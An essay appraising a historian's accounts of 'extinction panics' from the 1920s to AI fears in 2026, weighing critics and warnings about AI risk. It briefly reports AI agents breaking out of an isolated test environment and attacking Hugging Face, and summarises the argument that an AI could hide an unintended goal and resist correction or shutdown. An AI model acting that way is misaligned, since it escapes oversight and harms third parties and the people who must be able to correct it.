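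The detective novelist R. Austin Freeman argued in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921) that dependence on new technology was driving humanity towards degradation and even annihilation. Harper notes that *The New York Times* reviewed the argument enthusiastically. Freeman also had a cure in mind, as the word "Regeneration" in his title suggests.

Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, took the threat most literally. According to Harper, the Tokyo opening of *R.U.R.* convinced him of the danger, and he set out to build benevolent robots that would save humanity from being "destroyed by the pinnacle of its creation". Harper dates the opening to 1923, which is probably a year too early, because the Tsukiji Little Theatre, where the play was staged, did not open until June 1924. Nishimura's robot, Gakutensoku, went on show in Kyoto in 1928. It was a huge seated figure that could write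 and change its expression.

Few of these people were in a panic by Harper's definition, which requires a belief that humanity is beyond redemption. In an advertisement for Schiller's *Tantalus*, printed in the front of *Callinicus*, the publisher warns that man "will destroy himself, unless....". Most of the people Harper cites would have agreed that humanity would destroy itself unless it changed course, and that it still could. His looser description, a period of acute pessimism, fits them better, except for Haldane.

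It is harder to say whether the word "panic" fits the public. Harper writes that the conviction gripped ordinary people, but his evidence comes from prominent writers, scientists and politicians. The League's pamphlet shows that the message spread widely, but Haldane remarked in 1925 that chemical warfare was "on the programme of no party".

### Alarm and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, nine months after Churchill's essay, governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol that banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper cites it to show that people can act and that panics can recede. The protocol is also a good test of whether these fears were self-fulfilling. If the mood of the decade was fatalistic, and fatalism weakens the will to act, it is surprising that governments agreed to the ban.

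Those alarmed by gas seem to have favoured banning it. Churchill, who was frightened, wanted international agreements. Haldane, the calmest about gas of the people Harper cites, opposed a ban. The Washington Conference had already produced an agreement between several powers not to use gas against one another, and Haldane wanted Britain to denounce it at the earliest opportunity. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called his defence of gas a "gruesome book". That April, a newspaper article called *Modern Warfare* repeated the judgement of *The Times* that his conclusions ran "directly counter to current opinion".

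Nobody can say how much the alarm contributed to the ban. Diplomats reached the Washington agreement in 1922, before Churchill wrote, and they had the memory of the trenches to motivate them. The ban still allowed states to make and store chemical weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the mid-1930s. Harper says only that nobody deployed chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, and fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the treaty does.

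Some people remained afraid even after the Protocol. In January 1929, the newspaper report *Gas Warfare* carried the Earl of Halsbury's estimates of how a gas attack could wipe out London's population in twelve hours.

The atomic bomb is a better example of a self-fulfilling fear. The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. In 1939 he helped bring atomic research to President Roosevelt's attention because he was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. In a newsletter note for The New York Times, Harper says that both fatalism and stubborn optimism can be self-fulfilling. Szilard's distrust of a rival was enough to make his fear self-fulfilling, though he was not a fatalist and was not driven by optimism.

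### After Hiroshima

Churchill's claim that humanity had the tools to exterminate itself was false in 1924, as Haldane's arithmetic suggests. A few bombs like those of August 1945 could not have done it either. The hydrogen bombs of the 1950s, in large numbers, made extinction a serious possibility. Harper accepts that the Cold War's bouts of nuclear fear rested on "all-too-real threats". He grew up near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his note for The New York Times, he traces his interest in catastrophe to family stories of the 1979 accident there, when his grandparents refused to leave or be afraid.

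The history of nuclear fear also conflicts with the idea that frightened people give up. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein asked in a manifesto whether people would put an end to the human race or renounce war, which is close to the question in Churchill's title. Scientists responded by founding the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Churchill, near the end of his second term as prime minister, had come to hope that fear would keep people alive. He told the Commons that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror", because nobody would start a war that would destroy everyone.

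Harper is harsher about the 1960s and 1970s, when he says experts "ginned up" fears of famine and a population explosion. The best-known example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That did not happen, and the world's population has more than doubled since. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine Reason called him a false prophet who was never right yet never doubted himself.

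But if Ehrlich was never in doubt, he shared the fear that Harper's verb suggests he was only stirring up. Population was growing at a record rate in the late 1960s. The forecasters were wrong about food because they underestimated how fast farmers would raise their yields. The alarm did do harm, though not by making people passive. In the mid-1970s Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many of them poor and under heavy pressure to agree, so the burden fell much as it had in the eugenists' schemes. Ehrlich also predicted mass famine, not extinction, so his prediction fits awkwardly in a history of that idea.

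Harper's dates also conflict. In 2020 he dated the fear that humans would cause their own extinction to Hiroshima, and held that earlier writers saw the danger as coming mainly from nature. In the 2024 essay he finds the same fear fully formed in 1924. The texts favour his later view, and *The World Set Free* suggests that even 1924 is too late. Distinguishing the fear from the means partly reconciles the two accounts. Before 1945 people already imagined humanity destroying itself, and afterwards they could point to a weapon that might eventually do it. On this reading, Hiroshima made the human threat much easier to believe, but the change from a natural threat to a human one came earlier.

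### A panic every hundred years?

Harper does not claim in the text that extinction panics follow a hundred-year cycle, and newspaper editors usually write the headlines. He says that a major extinction panic happened a century ago and that the similarities are unnerving. Some of his examples are roughly a century apart: the last-man stories of the early nineteenth century, the panic of the 1920s, and that of the 2020s. Others are Wells's dying sun in 1895, several waves of nuclear fear, the population alarm, and bursts of AI hype in the 1960s and 1980s. With so many episodes to choose from, a historian could find a precedent at almost any interval.

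Harper's explanation of panics does not imply a cycle either. If panics follow rapid change in science, technology and politics, there is no reason to expect one every hundred years. He also writes that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, which is hard to reconcile with his view that these fears arrive in brief spikes.

Mark Jarzombek, who teaches architecture at MIT, wrote in *Extinction Fever* (2024) that extinction had become part of everyday speech for the first time in human history. Harper's evidence from the 1920s does not rule this out, because it consists mainly of what seven well-known men wrote or built, and nobody polled the public about human extinction in 1924.

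## Climate collapse and AI: how Harper reads the fears of the 2020s

For the 2020s, Harper can also draw on the words of ordinary people. Harper opens the 2024 essay at a dinner for academics and students after a talk on climate justice, where one student asked whether they would need to buy guns. She assumed that the planet was close to catastrophe, that people would soon live in walled communities, and that Republicans would have the weapons. She wanted to protect those close to her. The speaker advised her to think less about guns and more about growing vegetables.

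Harper says the conversation stuck with him because views like the student's have become commonplace. He points to new therapies for climate anxiety and a public debate about whether it is moral to have children. He objects above all to the assumption behind such fears that people are violent and selfish and that survival is a "zero-sum war over resources". He associates this view with political conservatism, and thinks people on the left who despair about the climate have absorbed it. The student feared Republicans, but a right-wing survivalist would have recognised her picture of the future. Even the speaker's gentler reply came close to accepting her premise, since a vegetable patch, like a gun, is a way to prepare for collapse.

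Harper thinks certainty of disaster is comforting because it "relieves us of the moral obligation to act". He gives no evidence that people who despair about the climate do less about it, and the student in his anecdote was plainly ready to act. The anecdote better supports a slightly different claim, that fatalism misdirects effort. Buying guns doesn't cut emissions, and it gives neighbours a reason to buy guns too.

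Harper is also wary of the hope that engineers will save everyone. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Harper thinks people who put their faith in it are avoiding a political problem. The particles would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide, so governments would have to keep spraying for as long as the gas stayed in the air. They would also have to agree on how much cooling to aim for and whom to compensate if rainfall shifted, which would be hard for countries that cannot agree to burn less coal. Researchers who see geoengineering as a temporary measure while emissions fall can accept all of this, so the criticism applies mainly to people who expect it to replace cutting emissions.

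### What Harper said about AI in 2024

In the 2024 essay, Harper argues that the worries of today's AI engineers date from the early twentieth century, though he does not simply dismiss the danger from AI as imaginary. The engineers want machines to share human values, they fear that dependence on technology will sap human ingenuity, and some of them fear a takeover like the one in *R.U.R.* Harper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. Hinton wants a way to ensure that machines smarter than people still do things that benefit people, and Nishimura wanted much the same of his robot. Harper adds that machines did not replace human life and labour as some people in the 1920s had predicted, nor did they do so during the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s.

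Harper concludes that people should worry without panicking. He calls for well-funded government programmes and international cooperation that take "A.I. and other existential risks seriously", and complains that society has left such matters to private businesses and billionaires. He also rejects the belief that people are "too greedy to develop A.I. slowly and safely". So he thinks slow and safe development is possible and, evidently, desirable, which is most of what many AI safety campaigners ask for.

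It can make sense to ask the public to pay for protection against a danger while telling them that forecasts of such dangers usually fail, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. The harder question is how much to spend, because answering it requires an estimate of how likely the danger is, which a history of earlier fears cannot provide.

Harper went into more detail on *The Gray Area*, a Vox podcast, in the episode *A brief history of extinction panics*, released on 26 February 2024. In the published extract, *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, he tells the host, Sean Illing, that Silicon Valley is in the grip of "a science fiction ideology". He accepts that AI poses real risks, but thinks the industry gets its ideas about them from films like *The Matrix*. He also warns that the term "existential risk" covers lost potential as well as extinction,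 so it could apply to a future in which humanity survives but never settles space or creates digital minds. Someone at an AI company who calls AI an existential risk may therefore not be predicting that anybody will die.

### The *Atlantic* articles

Harper sounds much more dismissive in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which *The Atlantic* published on 6 June 2025. He describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as "impressive probability gadgets" that guess which word is likely to come next. He mocks Mark Zuckerberg for first promising that Facebook would help friendship flourish and then promising AI friends. He also says that "nothing about this is inevitable", in a passage that Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reproduces. He finds hope in a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults,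 expected AI to make the United States better.

*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026, is a sharp reply to the article. The writer objects that predicting the next word is only the first stage of training, and that a model at that stage does not answer questions. When the writer asked GPT-2, an old model of this kind, who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence with invented history. Companies then train their models to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. One reader replied that a finished model is still predicting words, and that the later training only shifts the odds. The reader is right that these models produce text piece by piece, but we can infer very little from that about what they can do with the text. While drafting the piece, the writer had Claude, Anthropic's AI, download and install GPT-2.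 In another window, Claude read a screenshot of an error message and repaired a crashing video game.

Whether a model understands anything also matters less to the question of extinction than readers of Harper's article might think. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage with or without understanding. When Harper writes that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, he is also making a forecast, although in 2024 he had told his readers that the first step was to refuse to indulge in certainty about the future.

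Since then Harper has written more about what AI does to people who use it. Faculty Focus summarises his view as being that colleges should do whatever it takes to limit the harm, even ban devices across campus. In *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (*The Atlantic*, 2 June 2026), he calls these failures "sin". He applies the word to companies that sell digital girlfriends to lonely young people, and to a billionaire's plan to sell intelligence as a utility, like water. He lists the harms that secular critics usually discuss, including environmental damage, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, and calls these "arguably the most pressing issues presented by AI". But he writes that even if all of them were solved, AI would still unsettle the idea of human dignity.

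Harper does not include human extinction on the list. He comes closest when he remarks that many leaders in Silicon Valley want to create a digital successor species because they believe humanity's evolutionary destiny is to produce a higher intelligence. This remark recalls his work on eugenics, as does his quotation from Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, in which Leo warns against burdening the most vulnerable for the sake of "a supposed optimization of the species".

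Harper also argues in the essay that people who define humanity by what machines can't yet do will have less and less to defend. Christians can avoid this, he says, because they believe that God made human beings in his image, which no machine can change. Harper, who calls himself a "not especially observant Presbyterian", does not ask anyone to convert, but he thinks people must start from the premise that humans have a universal nature worth protecting. This returns to the subject of his dissertation, environmental nihilism, which was his name for what people felt when science took away that kind of assurance. In the essay, he looks for a way to get some of it back.

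Harper's emphasis has shifted a good deal since January 2024, from existential risk to ordinary harms and dehumanisation. In these later pieces he never withdraws his request that governments take existential risk from AI seriously, but he doesn't repeat it in the 2026 essay.

### What past survival proves

Harper sees reason for optimism in the many generations that wrongly expected to be the last. This reasoning suffers from observer selection bias, because only people whose world survived can look back and count the failed predictions of its end.

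Suppose there are 2,000 planets like this one, and each goes through ten extinction alarms. On half of them the alarms are always baseless, so people survive on all 1,000. On the other half each alarm carries a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so people survive on roughly 350 of these planets. A historian on any of the 350 can truthfully write that ten generations expected the end and all ten were wrong, but the next alarm still carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone there.

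The record of survival is still some evidence of safety. About 1,350 planets now have historians, and 1,000 of those planets are safe, so a historian who knew only these figures could put the odds of living on a safe planet at nearly three to one, up from even odds before the alarms. Some philosophers would leave the odds unchanged, because no historian could have observed anything except survival. Even with the better odds, the average chance of extinction in the eleventh alarm is about 2.6 per cent, which is too high for comfort.

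Observer selection affects only some of what Harper says about failed predictions. If machines had taken over most human work in the 1960s, plenty of people would have been left to report it, so that failure is ordinary evidence that the forecasters were bad at forecasting. But the machines have changed since then. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, fourteen months after Harper's essay, it put the figure for the best model at about an hour, on tasks that mostly involve software, and found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. This makes the disappointments of the 1960s and 1980s a poor guide to what current systems will be able to do, though ability at software does not show that a machine could or would kill everyone.

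Harper can answer part of this from the same essay. He writes that today's problems are "fundamentally new", that some past fears were about real threats, and that humanity has survived "at least for now". These concessions are sensible, but they mean that the history of false alarms is weak evidence about whether the present alarm is false.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that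 AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the reaction "an online panic".

Harper does not seem to have published a response. His point about the two meanings of existential risk would not help much here, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about people dying. His complaint about fatalism is more relevant. Forlini wrote that Coxon had failed to tell the public what to do, and that such posts leave people anxious and unsure. That seems a little harsh, because Coxon did have a proposal. The Washington Times (2026) reported his hope for "pacing agreements" between American companies. He thought these had become more feasible because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment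 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. But far more people will have taken in the prospect of death by 2030 than his proposal.

Five days after Coxon's post, Torres (2026) described the times differently in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, using the term "existential mood" for a public mood that rests on assumed answers to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it could come. These questions have right and wrong answers, so a gloomy mood can be correct. Harper's word "panic" makes this harder to see because it implies that people are overreacting.

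Harper's theory of elite panic, which traces such fears to anxiety about losing privilege, explains the people giving the warnings less well. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees belong to one of the few groups whose status has been rising with AI, yet they asked for limits on the work that raised it, and Coxon gave up his job.

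Harper could reply that the signatories may well fear for their position, since automated AI development means that AI systems do the research the signatories now do themselves. But people who cared mainly about their position would also have reason to keep quiet, because their companies benefit greatly from the race. The letter also does not fit his definition of an extinction panic, since people who thought humanity was beyond redemption would be unlikely to petition a government. The signatories want something close to what Harper asked for in 2024.

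Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects fatalism, even though his company is one of those that Harper doesn't want to leave in charge. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He and Harper can agree on this because rejecting fatalism doesn't determine who should build AI or how fast.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

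Other critics think that talk of extinction mostly helps the industry. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a *New Republic* article from May, observed that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that month that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks they distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

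Richard Seymour develops the argument furthest, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that a machine that might end the human race must be immensely powerful, so investors will want a share in it. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but that their warning still works as an advertisement. Coxon himself wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", as Williamson reported in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (2026).

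The computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, also thinks the people at these companies are sincere. The more he talks to sources there, the more he thinks that commitment to futurist ideas drives their irresponsible behaviour. Harper told Illing something similar about science fiction.

But a claim can be good for business and also true, so Seymour needs a separate argument that the danger is unreal. He attacks the theory, which he traces to Nick Bostrom, that training may give an AI a goal its makers did not intend, such as not being switched off. The AI would then have a reason to hide the goal, gather resources and resist correction. Seymour answers that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. When researchers say that a model wants something, he says, they are only describing a regular pattern in its output, and that description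 cannot cause anything.

He is right that describing a pattern does not create a cause. But something in the machine produces the pattern, and it can do harm whatever we call it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need an inner life to do so. Newport thinks the attack points to more "cyber mayhem" in the near future, not to catastrophe. That objection is more useful because later events can test it.

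The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects extinction by 2030, but he defends Coxon against people who tried to smear him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) separates what Coxon could know from what he was guessing. Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think, but having worked there does not settle whether they are right.

The science writer Philip Ball similarly complains, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has imposed the whole story of AI destroying humanity, taking advantage of a long history of tales about intelligent machines.

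Harper's research helps to show how long that history is, which counts against Ball's stronger claim. Čapek, Freeman and Nishimura worried about machines decades before there was an AI industry, so the industry did not invent the fear, though it may have exploited it. Ball also says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. But someone could agree with everything he says about credulous journalists and still want to know whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or nearly zero.

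Harper has moved closer to these critics but does not fully agree with them. When he wrote in 2025 of Silicon Valley's "con artistry", he was mainly attacking the idea that chatbots think, feel and make good friends, not the claim that AI might kill people. He has also asked governments to act on existential risk, which would make little sense if he thought the risk was only advertising.

Harper and Seymour could agree about one argument the companies use. Seymour asks why people would keep building something they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and answers that they use the risk as their justification, reasoning that if responsible people do not build it, worse people will. This argument is also fatalistic, though about rivals rather than the end of the world. It rests on the belief, which Harper rejected in 2024, that people are too greedy to develop AI slowly and safely.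 The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking governments to help prove that belief wrong.
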